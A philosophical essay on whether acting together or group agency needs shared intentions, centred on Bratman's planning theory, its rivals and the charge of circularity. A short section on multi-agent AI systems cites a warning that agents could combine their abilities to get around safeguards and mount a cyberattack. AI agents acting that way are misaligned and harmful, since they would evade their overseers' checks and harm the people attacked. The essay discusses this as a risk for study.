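# Whether groups of interacting agents can constitute a single collective agent

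## Acting side by side, acting together, and being one agent

Philosophers of action who study collective agency ask what separates people who do something together from people who merely act at the same time, and whether a group, such as a company or a state, can itself be an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* traces the idea back to Aristotle, but the present debate took its name and one of its standard examples from a 1990 paper by the American philosopher John Searle.

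In Searle's example, people sitting around a park run to a shelter in the middle when it starts to rain, each independently of what the others intend or do. In a second case, the same people are dancers in an outdoor ballet, and the choreography has them all converge on that shelter. An onlooker might see exactly the same movements both times, but only the dancers are doing something together.

Because the example holds everything else fixed, including the movements, Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, concludes that the difference has to lie in the people's intentions, or perhaps in other attitudes of theirs. Searle's own answer is similar. Each person in the rain has an intention they could express as "I am running to the shelter". Each dancer has that intention too, but has it because of another intention that has to be expressed with "we",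 namely "We are performing this part of the piece". Ordinary language does not mark this contrast clearly. "We ran to the shelter" can mean just that each of us ran there, which Ludwig calls the distributive reading, and this is true of both groups. It can also mean that we did it together, which is the collective reading and is true only of the dancers.

Coordination does not distinguish acting together from acting side by side. People running for shelter, for example, take care not to collide. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Michael Bratman (2022) borrows Margaret Gilbert's case of people walking alongside each other on a crowded pavement. They constantly respond to one another in complicated ways, but they are not going for a walk together.

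Still, the step from "same movements" to "different minds" is quick. One reason for caution, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, is that philosophers in the tradition of Elizabeth Anscombe understand intention through intentional action, not as a mental state behind it, so they need not look for the difference inside anyone's head. Another is that the example holds everything fixed only during the run. The dancers have presumably rehearsed, and somebody told them where to go. Brian Epstein has argued that some group actions depend on facts like these, including a group's history or the act of an outsider. For example, an official may have to convene a meeting before its members can decide anything. One can answer that rehearsals matter to the ballet only through their effects on the dancers' minds, but that answer works less well for the meeting.

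### Three levels

Philip Pettit, who developed a theory of group agency with Christian List, distinguishes three levels at which many agents can combine. At the lowest level, many actions have one effect. For example, large numbers of people acting separately do severe damage to the environment, which none of them intends and none could do alone. At the second level, many agents perform one action, as when two people carry a sofa up the stairs. At the highest level, many agents make up one further agent. The usual example is a company, which has targets, forms a view of its market and acts on that view.

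Some philosophers would count the environmental damage as something people do together, not just side by side, even though they don't intend it. These philosophers are right only if the polluters do act together, which is the point in dispute.

### What counts as an agent

Whether the two people with the sofa make up an agent depends on what an agent is. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) sets three conditions. An agent has states that represent how things are, has states that specify how it would like things to be, and can act on its surroundings to get what it wants, given how it takes things to be. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to the kitchen to get it meets all three.

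Even simple systems can be agents. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit imagines a small robot that rolls around a table and stands up any bottle lying on its side. It fails if the lights are off or if the bottle is so near the edge that lifting it knocks it to the floor, and a photograph of a fallen bottle will fool it. When the photograph fools it, the robot is responding to how things appear, and we can reasonably ascribe representations to a system that can get things wrong in this way. On Pettit's general account, birds and cats are agents but trees are not, because an agent keeps to certain purposes, forms reliable representations of its environment and reliably acts on them to satisfy its purposes, at least when conditions are normal.

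This definition requires neither consciousness nor language, and not everyone accepts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes Donald Davidson's rival view that only creatures with language have the attitudes that intentional action needs. Others think the definition is too strict, since simple organisms may act without representing anything. Ludwig follows Searle in holding that a mental state must be conscious or dispose its owner to conscious states, and he sees no reason to believe that groups have any. Enactivists apply a biological test because they ground agency in the way living things maintain themselves. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) notes that two enactivists have used this test to deny that current language models are agents. The consciousness test and the biological test each rule out group agents almost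 without examining any groups. List and Pettit's definition is a good starting point because it leaves the matter open.

On Pettit's view, companies meet it because their decision-making structure would lead them to revise their judgments if the evidence changed, and then to change their conduct to match. Critics reply that a company is only a web of contracts, as a market is, and that we speak figuratively when we say that "the market" thinks bank shares are too expensive. Pettit answers that one might as well argue that animals are not agents because trees, which also consist of cells, are not. How the parts are organised matters more than what they are, and the critics overlook a company's structure.

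People carrying a sofa together perform one action, and they may well share an intention. List denies that this is enough to make them a group agent, though group agents often rely on joint action among their members. When workers go on strike, or villagers cooperate to provide a public good, the agents are still the individuals, even if they intend the result together.

One could object that if the bottle robot qualifies as an agent with a single purpose, the two people carrying the sofa should count as a small, short-lived agent too. They also have a single purpose, and they will tilt the sofa when the landing turns out to be narrow. List would reply that the pair fails his test for group agency, which is that we cannot explain the group's behaviour without ascribing agency to it. The carriers' individual beliefs and intentions already explain every tilt and pause, whereas the robot contains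 no smaller agents whose beliefs and intentions could explain its behaviour. I think this reply succeeds for the sofa carriers, but it makes the line between joint action and group agency depend on which explanations we can do without, and that line may not be sharp.

One argument that a group acting together is itself an agent comes from the grammar of "we". "I sang the anthem" and "We sang the anthem" differ only in their subject, so if "I" names the singer in the first, "we" ought to name a plural singer in the second. Ludwig blocks this argument by reading the plural sentence as describing one event with more than one agent. On that reading, people can sing together without the group being an additional singer.

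An individual can be part of a larger agent without sharing its aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a graduate student at a time when the United States is funding more physics to win the space race against the Soviet Union. The student does research on rockets and satellites, teaches undergraduates, and would not have entered the field without the funding. But the student does not care about the space race, only about a career, a family and the mortgage. If the United States is an agent, the student is part of it and helps it pursue an aim the student does not share. By contrast, even a bored dancer who is in a ballet only for the fee intends that the company perform the piece.

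The case is persuasive but limited, because it concerns only one member, who is far from the people making the decisions. The officials who set the budget may well have shared an intention, and nothing in the story suggests that a state could have aims if no one in it shared any.

### Intentions as parts of plans

Unlike the student, the bored dancer has an intention directed at what the group is doing. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, objects that the older view of intentions as combinations of desires and beliefs leaves out planning. A person can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing there is time for only one, but it would be irrational to intend both.

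Bratman's later example is a plan to visit a sister in Boston next month. The plan is partial: it settles that the trip will happen but leaves open, say, how to get from the airport to the sister's house, because people have limited ability to work out details in advance and will often know more later. Having the plan puts the traveller under three kinds of rational pressure. The first is to fill in the plan, since there will be no trip unless the traveller buys a ticket in time. The second is to keep it consistent with the traveller's other plans and beliefs, which rules out a ticket to Paris for the same days. The third is to keep it stable, and not to reopen the question of going unless something new comes up. On this theory, an intention is an element in such a plan, and it lets people coordinate what they do over time and with one another.

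Intending also takes more than pursuing an aim. Bratman describes an ambidextrous player who plays two video games at once, trying with each hand to hit a target. The player knows that the machines are linked so that hitting both targets is impossible. Trying for both makes sense because it raises the chance of hitting one, but intending to hit each would violate the demand that intentions be consistent. The bottle robot has an aim, but nothing in its behaviour requires a plan. So a system can be an agent without having intentions in Bratman's sense. Bratman also allows that there may be planners who are good at anticipating others but cannot share an intention with anyone.

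### What a reductive account tries to do

A reductive account of acting together is meant to explain it using only concepts from the theory of single agents. It may refer to individuals' intentions, beliefs and plans, and to relations among these, but not to a new kind of intention or a group mind. It also may not presuppose the idea of acting together, because the explanation would then be circular.

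Bratman's account is of this type. He builds a shared intention out of individual intentions that refer to one another in suitable ways, and claims that when people with such intentions proceed rationally, they will normally be acting together. He claims only that these conditions are sufficient. Other creatures, or people on other occasions, might act together in some other way, so a group that lacks Bratman's structure could still be acting together.

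Ludwig defends the weaker view that we can understand the intentions of people who act together using only concepts we already need for individual action. He does not promise to analyse shared intentions into individual ones. Searle rejects reduction and takes the "we" form of intention to be basic. That does not commit him to group minds, because on his view each "we" intention is in an individual's head. Most people in the debate accept some version of both of Searle's claims, that collective intentionality is irreducible and that only individuals have intentional states. The dispute over reduction is therefore independent of the dispute over group agents. Someone could think that the shared intention to carry a sofa reduces to individual intentions and still firmly believe that companies are agents.

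### Groups of AI agents

The same distinctions apply to multi-agent AI systems, which *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) defines as collections of autonomous agents that interact in a common environment and may cooperate or compete. Today the agents are usually programs built on language models, which produce text and can operate other software. In a research system built by the AI company Anthropic, a lead agent coordinates the work and delegates parts of it to specialised subagents that run in parallel. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* describes a looser arrangement, in which a coordinator starts several workers that take tasks from a shared queue.

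*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) warns that several simple systems might inadvertently form a larger agent, with capabilities and goals that none of them has alone. One danger it mentions is that agents with individually harmless abilities could combine them to get around safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. But such an attack would not by itself be evidence of a larger agent. The agents might have acted jointly, as the sofa carriers do, or each might have done its own task, with harm resulting as it does in the pollution case.

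## Bratman's account of shared intention

Bratman holds that when several agents bring about one result, whether they acted jointly normally depends on whether a shared intention guided them. He first identifies the roles that shared intention plays in people's lives, then asks what could play those roles.

### What shared intentions are for

In the 1993 version of Bratman's account, a shared intention coordinates people's actions and planning, and gives them a framework for bargaining. Butterfill's *Joint Action and Development* (2012) illustrates this with two people who share an intention to cook dinner. They prepare the ingredients in the right order, and each brings things that go with what the other brings. They may still have to argue about what to cook, but they do so on the assumption that they will cook it together.

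These jobs resemble those of an intention in an individual's planning, and similar standards apply. The cooks' plans, taken together, must be consistent and settle on the necessary means in time. If both cooks bring wine and neither brings food, dinner fails, even though each shopping list was consistent.

In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) treats the purpose of shared intentions as helping people organise what they think and do. People who share an intention often hold one another to account, but he sees this as supporting shared intentions, not as part of their purpose.

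Bratman then looks for a set of suitably related individual intentions that would serve these functions whenever each person is rational in the ordinary way. If such a set exists, he thinks we have reason to say it is a shared intention, or at least one important kind of shared intention.

Shared intention requires more than an equilibrium that is common knowledge. Suppose two friends are walking down Fifth Avenue together and a stranger happens to be walking alongside them at about the same pace. Each of the three is doing what suits him best given what the others are doing, which is what game theorists call an equilibrium. This is also common knowledge among them: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. But all of this is also true of either friend and the stranger, so it cannot be what makes the friends' walk a joint one.

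### Five building blocks

In his 2022 lecture, Bratman gives a set of conditions for two people, Ann and Bill, to share an intention to travel together to Boston.

First, Ann and Bill each intend that the two of them travel to Boston together. To avoid circularity, Bratman uses "together" in a neutral sense that also covers two strangers on the same plane. Ann's intention is about the whole trip, not just her part, and Bratman argues that people can intend such things even though the other person's part is up to that person. The stranger on Fifth Avenue has no such intention. In one version of the case, he would like to thwart the other walkers but cannot do so without physically interfering. He expects that they will all continue down the street and acts on that expectation, but he does not intend that they continue.

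Second, the intentions interlock. Ann intends that they travel to Boston partly by way of Bill's intention that they do so, and Bill intends that they travel there partly by way of hers. Without this condition, Ann could fulfill her intention that they go to Boston by throwing Bill into the trunk of her car and driving him there. Bratman calls this the mafia sense of "we're going". It would not be a joint trip even if Bill had been planning to do the same to Ann.

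Interlocking can also be missing where nobody uses force. Ludwig (2015), in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, imagines four people whose apartments open onto a courtyard. Each knows that the other three practise the national anthem at six o'clock with their windows open, to prepare for an audition, and decides to sing along. So each intends that the four of them sing the anthem together, but none of them thinks that the others intend this too. They do sing it together, but Ludwig denies that they do so intentionally.

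Third, Ann and Bill each intend that they travel by way of sub-plans that mesh, meaning sub-plans that can all be carried out. Two people might each intend that they paint their house, partly because of the other's intention, while one intends to paint it yellow and the other blue. Or Ann might know that Bill wants to drive and trick him into taking the train. Both cases lack a commitment to finding a way of acting together that fits both people's plans.

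Two painters can share an intention to paint the house before their sub-plans mesh, for example when they have not yet agreed on a colour. Because they intend their plans to mesh, they have a reason to discuss the colour before either goes to the shop. But *Cooperation* points out that a painter who deliberately buys a colour the other has rejected may undermine the shared intention, especially if there were other colours at a similar price.

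This block also includes mutual responsiveness. Ann and Bill each intend to adjust to what the other plans and does, in ways that keep the joint trip on course. These adjustments must support the trip because enemies also respond to each other. Two soldiers fighting to the death watch each other's movements closely but pursue no joint end.

The fourth condition is persistence interdependence. Other things equal, Ann's intention that they travel lasts if and only if Bill's does. This might be because the trip would be no fun alone, because each needs the other's help in boarding the plane, or because they have exchanged promises. Bratman (2014) illustrates the first kind of dependence with Romeo and Juliet and the second with piano movers. The condition applies only to how long the intentions last, because if neither could form the intention until the other had, it would be hard to see how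 they ever got started.

Suppose instead that Bill would keep intending the joint trip whatever Ann decided. If she dropped out, he could carry out his intention only by something like the trunk method. When their intentions are interdependent, each can to some extent trust the other to continue if they continue themselves.

Fifth, all of this is largely out in the open, so Ann and Bill can each know about it from the evidence they have. If each had the right intentions but neither could tell that the other did, they could hardly choose a flight together, and a shared intention is supposed to make such joint planning possible.

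Bratman limits the account to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others. A string quartet is a central case, but an orchestra with a conductor is not. He accepts that interlocking and interdependence get more complicated as groups grow, but leaves those complications aside.

### Why Ann helps with the luggage

People who do things together usually help each other. None of the five blocks includes a duty to help, but Bratman derives this tendency from the norms that already apply to one person's plans.

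Ann intends that she and Bill both fly to Boston, with Bill taking part through his own intention, so Bill's getting onto the plane is part of her end. If she intended only to fly there herself, the demand to fill in her plan would apply only to things like her own ticket and bags. But if she knows that Bill cannot manage his luggage alone, helping him is a means to her end, and doing nothing about it would be incoherent in the same way as planning a trip and never buying a ticket. The demand for consistency also gives her a reason not to obstruct him, for example by hiding his passport. The same norms apply to Bill, and because each knows that the other's intention will last as long as their own, both can expect to have to fit in with the other's plans.

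The argument depends on Ann intending, and not merely expecting, that Bill will come. If she only expected it, she could still consider an option that would prevent him from coming, and would just have to change her belief if she chose that option. Because she intends it, she is under pressure to rule the option out. This is why Bratman includes the other person's participation in the content of each intention, and why the stranger, who only makes predictions, has no comparable reason to help anyone.

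The pressure to help can be slight. Bratman admits that someone might intend a joint activity while feeling confident that the other person will not need help and regarding any help as too much trouble. He calls such cases attenuated. He also describes two admirers of Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness, singing a duet although neither would help if the other faltered. He accepts that they are singing together, so a disposition to help is normal in joint action but not essential.

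The parties can also have different reasons for taking part. One painter may hate the old colour and the other the mildew. If Ann leaves Bill struggling with his bags, the account implies only that she is irrational, other things equal. Planning norms do not determine whether she has also failed in an obligation to him.

For Bratman, Ann and Bill do not become an additional subject with its own intentions. He is willing to call such a pair a "causal agent" in a modest sense, because their connected intentions have effects as a structure. But he follows Davidson in thinking that a subject who intends one thing must have many other attitudes that fit with it, and two people who share a plan for a trip usually share too little else. This argument is weaker for a couple who have run a farm together for forty years. Pettit's bottle robot has hardly any attitudes and still counts as an agent, so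 the argument gives a reason to deny that the pair has intentions, but not that it is a simpler kind of agent.

### From 1992 to 2014

Bratman has expanded his account since it first appeared in *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992). That paper begins by observing that two people can paint a house together without cooperating, for example because neither knows what the other is doing, or because they know and don't care. According to Hoffman's *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (2003), the paper identifies three features of cooperation: mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. *Shared Intention* (1993) focuses on the intention itself. *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action* lists its three conditions: each party intends the joint activity, each intends it to come about because of both intentions and meshing sub-plans,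 and this is common knowledge. Bratman added persistence interdependence in 1997. Ludwig lists five conditions from the 2014 book *Shared Agency*.

| | 1993 paper | 2014 book | 2022 lecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each intends the joint activity | Yes | Yes (A) | First block |
| The intentions interlock | Yes | Yes (A) | Second block |
| Each intends meshing sub-plans | Yes | Yes, as a consequence of intending mutual responsiveness (A) | Third block, together with mutual responsiveness |
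| Each believes that the intentions will succeed and depend on each other | No | Yes (B) | Not a separate block |
| The intentions do depend on each other to persist | No | Yes (C) | Fourth block |
| Openness | Common knowledge | Common knowledge (D) | Fifth block: each can know of the others from evidence |
| Mutual responsiveness leads from the intention to the action | No | Yes (E) | Expected when the blocks function properly |

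In the book, conditions A to D are enough for a shared intention, and E must also hold for the parties to act on it together in the full sense.

Ludwig thinks A may be enough by itself. Suppose the members of a group have the intentions described in A, but their circumstances are desperate. They doubt that they will succeed and that the others will persevere, and their intentions do not depend on each other. Nevertheless, everyone carries on and the plan works. If they acted together intentionally, they did so without B, C or D. If they did not, it is hard to see how adding B, C and D would have made the difference. If A is sufficient, then A to D together are also sufficient, but so is A combined with any irrelevant condition.

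Ludwig recognises that the extra conditions, unlike the hats, have a purpose. They make the arrangement more stable, and people who have no idea whether the others will persevere are badly placed to bargain or plan with them. But an individual's intention can guide action even when the person has little confidence in it. Ludwig's argument therefore gives good reason to think that a shared intention consists of the intentions in A, and that B to D describe circumstances in which it works well.

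Within A, the 2014 version derives mesh from mutual responsiveness, but Ludwig suspects that responsiveness should instead be derived from mesh. For example, a team of saboteurs may have orders not to contact one another during a mission, to reduce the risk of discovery. They cannot respond to one another, but they are still carrying out the mission together, and it matters that their plans fit.

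Condition E has attracted a separate objection. Bratman considers two divers who have practised until their dives are synchronised, and two explorers who agree on a plan and then set out on separate expeditions. Each pair shares an intention, but its members do not need to adjust to each other along the way. Bratman calls this prepackaged cooperation and excludes it from the central cases. Habgood-Coote (2025), in *Collective action, work, and partial plans*, replies that this leaves out much ordinary work, since people divide labour partly so that they do not have to keep adjusting to one another.

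Habgood-Coote also denies that there is a sharp distinction here. A novice cook works out every step in advance, while an experienced one makes many decisions while cooking. Both carry out a plan and differ only in how much of it they filled in beforehand. Groups can differ in the same way. This is a good argument against treating the divers and explorers as a separate kind of case, but it does not affect conditions A to D, because Bratman already accepts that both pairs share an intention.

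### The strategy of sufficiency

In 1992 Bratman presented his conditions as necessary and sufficient. By 1997, as *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action* notes, he claimed only that they were sufficient, and allowed that shared intention might take more than one form. He calls this a strategy of sufficiency. It is enough for his reductive aim, which requires only one way of building a shared intention out of individual plans.

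A counterexample would therefore be a case in which the conditions hold but the people do not share an intention. Ludwig comes close with two gangsters from rival families in Miami, each of whom has orders to kidnap the other and take him to New York. Each plans to invite the other to the same deserted lot, overpower him there and put him in the trunk of a car, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Each is confident that he will succeed. So each intends that they go to New York partly by way of the other's intention, and their plans mesh until they reach the lot, but they obviously do not share an intention to go to New York together.

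Bratman can exclude the gangsters because he requires the parties to intend that their sub-plans mesh all the way down. But this requirement also excludes some ordinary cooperation. In another of Ludwig's cases, Sue and Jake agree to paint a house by starting on opposite sides and working clockwise. They misunderstand each other slightly, and Jake starts some distance from where Sue thinks he will. Each paints until reaching the place where the other began, and the house gets painted. They seem to have painted it together intentionally and done just what they intended, although their sub-plans did not fully mesh.

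A weaker requirement, that neither person plans to subvert the other's sub-plans, would include Sue and Jake. But it would exclude a pair of siblings who build something together while one occasionally spoils the other's work to avoid being outshone. Requiring only some of the sub-plans to mesh would include the gangsters again. Ludwig does not find a formula that sorts all these cases correctly, though he thinks the account needs adjusting and does not regard the problem as a fundamental objection.

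Cases like Sue and Jake's do not refute Bratman's central claim, because he offers only sufficient conditions and never said that full mesh was necessary. Ludwig compares this strategy to showing that someone can be a good person by pointing to someone who does more than duty requires, which proves the point but does not explain what being good consists of. Bratman also wants to conclude that the capacity to plan underlies the way human beings act together. He concedes that this does not follow from sufficient conditions, and offers it as an inference to the best explanation. The strength of that inference depends on how well his account fits ordinary cooperation, where small misunderstandings like Sue and Jake's are common.

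### Children and chimpanzees

The conditions require people to have intentions about other people's intentions and sub-plans. Very young children seem to do things together without being capable of that. According to several psychologists, children engage in joint action from around their first birthday. Butterfill's examples from studies of young children include tidying up toys together and pulling handles in sequence to make a dog puppet sing. In *Intentional joint agency*, Pacherie (2013) therefore proposes a "lite" notion of shared intention that requires less understanding of other minds.

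The age at which children begin to understand intentions is controversial, so Butterfill does not rest the objection on it. Some psychologists think that acting with others helps children develop an understanding of minds. If so, the earliest joint actions cannot depend on much of that understanding.

Bratman can answer that his conditions are only sufficient, so children may share intentions in some other way. Butterfill accepts this but argues from the functions that any shared intention must serve. One function is to coordinate planning. Colleagues who regularly meet for lunch at the same place and time can do this by habit, without any intentions about each other's intentions. But habit is not enough when the aim is new or the partner is unfamiliar, as in some of the things young children do with others. In such cases, people generally need to be able to track and influence each other's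 intentions. Butterfill concludes that young children engage in a different kind of joint action, which involves shared goals but no shared intentions. Bratman could accept that conclusion, since it does not undermine his account of the kind of joint action he describes.

In his lecture, Bratman considers whether the conditions are too demanding even for adults. He answers that much of the content can be tacit. People may consciously intend only that they do this together, and the rest may consist in dispositions to keep track of each other's intentions and respond to them. For example, someone who fails to support the other's part may react with "oh darn it!" He adds that different psychological mechanisms might serve the same function.

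The reply is convincing for adults, who rarely think about interlocking intentions while carrying a sofa, but it is less helpful with young children. Butterfill claimed that to understand intentions, people must be sensitive to some of the norms of planning and able to recognise them in good conditions, even if they cannot state them. Tacit contents still require that sensitivity to another person's plans, and whether two-year-olds have it is an empirical question.

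There is a similar disagreement about whether chimpanzees can share intentions. Citing the psychologist Michael Tomasello, Bratman suggests that great apes may be planners who cannot. Kaufmann (2026), in *Evolutionarily primitive social entities*, disagrees and applies Bratman's account to the chimpanzees of the Taï Forest in Ivory Coast, which hunt in groups. Before the hunt begins, a chimpanzee might anticipate that it will drive the prey towards another member of the group. Kaufmann argues that such planning does not require language or even concepts, and that chimpanzees can therefore have individual intentions with meshing sub-plans.

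Kaufmann draws on an experiment by Melis and Tomasello in which chimpanzees paid attention to a partner and showed some knowledge of the partner's role. Kaufmann suggests that when chimpanzees do not cooperate, they may lack interest rather than understanding. But an animal could know that it needs a partner and still treat the partner's behaviour as something to predict and exploit, which would put it in the position of the stranger on Fifth Avenue. Bratman's second condition requires it to intend that the partner take part through the partner's own intention. Kaufmann acknowledges that it is very controversial whether the hunts involve this kind of collaboration or just several animals pursuing the same prey at the same time, each with its own intention.

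## Whether Bratman's account is circular

Bratman's conditions explain shared intention only if we can say what each person intends without already mentioning a shared intention. He requires Ann and Bill each to intend that they travel to Boston together, and critics suspect that the word "together" brings in the very thing he wants to explain. Szigeti, in *Review of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Agency*, traces the problem to Bratman's demand that each person intend that "we J", where J is the joint activity, and not merely intend to contribute to it. The objection runs as follows:

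1. People act together when they act on a shared intention, and they share an intention to J when, among other things, each intends that they J.
2. J is something they do together.
3. Doing something together already involves a shared intention.
4. So the account explains shared intention by appealing to shared intention.

Bratman offers only sufficient conditions for shared intention, but his account could still be circular. The circular statement "If two people share an intention, then they share an intention" also gives a sufficient condition.

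A substitution makes the problem clearer. Let S stand for "Ann and Bill share an intention to travel together" and T for "Ann and Bill travel together". Leaving aside the further conditions, the account says:

S = Ann intends that T, and Bill intends that T.

If doing something together already involves a shared intention, then T means that Ann and Bill both travel to Boston because of S. Putting this in place of T gives:

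S = Ann intends that they both travel to Boston because of S, and Bill intends the same.

S now appears on both sides of the definition. If we replace the S on the right with its definition, we get a longer sentence that still contains S, however many times we repeat the step. Ann doesn't need to think an endless thought, because she may already have the concept of sharing an intention and use it. A philosopher who takes that concept as basic could stop the analysis there, but Bratman can't, because his account is meant to be reductive.

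Deleting "together" does not seem to avoid the circularity. The lecture notes *The Circularity Objection* compare two people who each intend that the two of them cycle to school together with two who each intend that the two of them cycle to school apart. If the second pair do what they intend, they have not acted jointly, so the word seems to be needed to pick out joint action.

### A neutral description of the trip

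Bratman replies by rejecting premise 3 for the sense of "together" he uses to describe the intentions. In that sense, two strangers in rows 5 and 30 of the same plane travel to Boston together. Let N be the corresponding fact about Ann and Bill, that both are on a plane that takes them to Boston. On Bratman's account, each of them intends that N. His other conditions add facts about how these intentions are related and what each person can know, but none of them mentions a shared intention. Substituting N for T in the definition therefore removes S from the right-hand side, so the regress doesn't start.

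N would also be true if Ann drugged Bill and wheeled him on board. This is harmless because the neutral description only has to describe what is to happen. The interlocking condition excludes this case, as it excludes the car trunk case.

If everything goes as Ann and Bill intend, their trip will be a joint action in the full sense, so their intentions refer to a joint action. *The Circularity Objection* explains why this is not a problem by comparing it with money. Suppose people intend certain pieces of paper to serve as a means of exchange and a store of value, and this intention makes the papers money. The intention is about things that are in fact money, but it does not describe them as money. Similarly, Ann's intention is about a trip that is in fact joint, but it describes it only as one that she and Bill both make.

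The weak sense of "together" has ordinary uses and was not invented to save the theory. In the notes' examples, people fill rooms with noise together and spill drinks together. Two people laughing may wake a baby though neither laughs loudly enough to do so alone. In another example, two people on opposite sides of a high wall pull on ropes and raise a heavy block. Neither can see the other, and each believes there is a motor at the far end of the rope. They raise the block together, though most philosophers in this area would probably deny that this is a joint action.

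Butterfill (2016), in *Planning for Collective Agency*, makes the same point with commuters who crowd into a lift and break it with their combined weight. They break it together, even if each was trying to keep the others out. A gang who broke it the same way, having agreed to put the lift out of order during a robbery, would normally also be exercising shared agency. Both groups break the lift together, so doing something together does not by itself require a shared intention.

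The weak sense of "together" also accounts for the cyclists. In this sense, two people cycle to school together if they take the same road at the same time, and apart if one leaves an hour later. The original argument therefore works only if "together" changes its meaning between premises 2 and 3, because premise 2 need only be true in the weak sense, while premise 3 is plausible only in the strong sense. Some philosophers doubt premise 3 even in the strong sense. *Cooperation* argues that people can cooperate without sharing an intention.

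### Conversations and agreements

Travel is an easy case because either person could also have made the trip alone. Strangers can share a plane by accident, but it is hard to see how they could have a conversation by accident. Yet Bratman's standard examples of acting together include having a conversation, playing in a string quartet and singing a duet. In his 1992 paper, he had already distinguished activities whose descriptions are neutral about cooperation from those whose descriptions imply it, and he stated his definition for the neutral ones.

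A conversation may have a neutral description after all. Two people make remarks in turn, each responding to the one before. This description also fits two drivers shouting at each other after a collision, who probably share no intention to talk. If two people each intend such an exchange to come about partly through the other's intention, and Bratman's other conditions hold, the result looks like an ordinary conversation. The objection that using a language at all depends on cooperation is a claim about language and would need its own defence.

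Agreements are a harder case, because two actors can say "I'll sell it for fifty" and "Done" on a stage without agreeing to anything. Describing the words is therefore not enough. An agreement also seems to require that both people mean to be bound by what they are doing together, which reintroduces shared intention.

One way to avoid circularity is to first define shared intention for activities with neutral descriptions, such as travelling and painting, and then use that concept to describe activities such as agreeing. This is no more circular than defining multiplication as repeated addition and then powers as repeated multiplication.

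The first stage must not depend on the second, however, and promises could make it do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a promise's power to create an obligation to a particular person may depend on shared agency. If Ann's and Bill's intentions could depend on each other only because the two had exchanged promises, the account might therefore be circular after all. Bratman avoids this by treating promises as only one possible source of the dependence. Critics have made a similar charge of circularity against Gilbert's account, in which people first express their readiness to commit themselves.

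So Bratman has at most a recipe for dealing with agreements. That is compatible with his aim of giving sufficient conditions for some important forms of acting together, but it makes it harder to argue that planning underlies all of them.

### Whether the neutral description is too weak

Avoiding circularity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a definition to be informative. "People act together when they are related as Searle's dancers are and his picnickers are not" does not use the concept it defines, but we learn nothing new from it. If someone explains shared intention as whatever guides joint action, and joint action as whatever a shared intention guides, the explanation is circular, but we still learn that the two are related much as one person's intention is related to that person's action. Bratman starts from that comparison and then adds conditions that explain more, such as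 why Ann is under rational pressure to help Bill with his luggage.

In *Bratman, Searle, and Simplicity*, Björn Petersson (2015) recalls his earlier criticism that the steps Bratman took in 1992 and 1997 to avoid circularity weaken the resulting notion of collective action. The trip to Boston shows why one might think so. If Ann intends only that she and Bill both be on the plane, she seems to intend two individual journeys, with nothing collective about them.

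Petersson (2008), in *Collectivity and Circularity*, proposes a different way to avoid the circularity. On his view, the participants do need some notion of collectivity, but it can be a purely causal one, explained in terms of dispositions and causal agency, that does not presuppose intention. For example, a crowd can be heavy enough to break a lift although none of its members is. The crowd then breaks the lift in the same sense that an acid dissolves a metal. People who act together intentionally need no stronger notion of collectivity than this, and in particular they do not need the concept of a jointly intentional action.

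Petersson is therefore closer to Bratman than the criticism suggests. Both hold that people can act together without thinking of what they do as an exercise of shared agency. Petersson also does not want to make collectivity basic, and his later theory of a special "we-mode" of intending does not rely on any primitive notion of it. But his causal notion describes the group as one cause, whereas "both are on the plane" does not. The causal notion fits the lift and the heavy block better than the plane, which would reach Boston without either passenger.

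Bratman replied in detail in his 2014 book. The answer that fits the rest of his theory is that the description of the activity was never meant to explain jointness by itself, since his central claim is about all the conditions together. He can also accept describing groups as causes, since he is willing to call Ann and Bill a causal agent in a modest sense. To answer Petersson, he then has to show that the other conditions add enough to explain jointness.

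Butterfill provides a way to test whether Bratman's account is circular. He starts with what he calls the Simple View, on which people exercise collective agency if each one's actions aim at their bringing about some result together, in the weak sense of "together". This view is not circular, but it is too weak. Two gangsters who pull guns on each other at the same moment, each saying "Let's walk!", would each intend that they walk together, and so would meet the condition without exercising collective agency. Bratman's interlocking condition rules out this case, because a gangster cannot rationally intend both to force the other to walk and to have the other walk by way of the other's own intention.

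His next case is more difficult. Two women are handcuffed to the steering wheel of a moving car that neither is strong enough to steer alone. Each wants both of them to die and plans to force the other at gunpoint to help drive over a cliff. When a jolt throws the guns out of reach, each realises that the other has the same intention and decides to rely on that instead. They now intend to drive over the cliff by way of each other's intentions and meshing sub-plans, and all this is common knowledge. Their intentions plausibly depend on each other too, since neither could carry on without the other. Butterfill compares them with Thelma and Louise, the friends in the film who are clearly acting together when they drive off a cliff to escape capture. The two women seem only to be exploiting each other.

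Butterfill does not regard the case as decisive, and Bratman could insist that the women are acting together in an unfriendly way. He accepts that admirers of Ayn Rand can play in a quartet together while denying that they have any obligations to one another. But if he wanted to exclude the women, he would have to add a condition on how each regards the other, and requiring each to treat the other as a partner in a shared activity would reintroduce the circularity. The charge of circularity therefore fails, but the need for a neutral description limits how Bratman can strengthen his conditions if they turn out to be too weak.

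### Whether Ann can intend what Bill will do

Even if the neutral description is adequate, Ann may not be able to intend that she and Bill both fly to Boston, since half of that is up to Bill. Searle raises a similar worry about American football, where no player can have "We are executing a pass play" as the whole content of an intention, because no one can execute a pass play alone. The lecture notes *Two (Failed?) Objections to Bratman* report that Bratman takes the worry to rest on the principle that people can intend only their own actions, and that he answers this principle with counterexamples from ordinary individual action. Butterfill's lift is another counterexample. A commuter who knows that all the others will get in regardless, and that the lift will break only if everyone is inside, can intend that they break the lift together simply by planning to get in.

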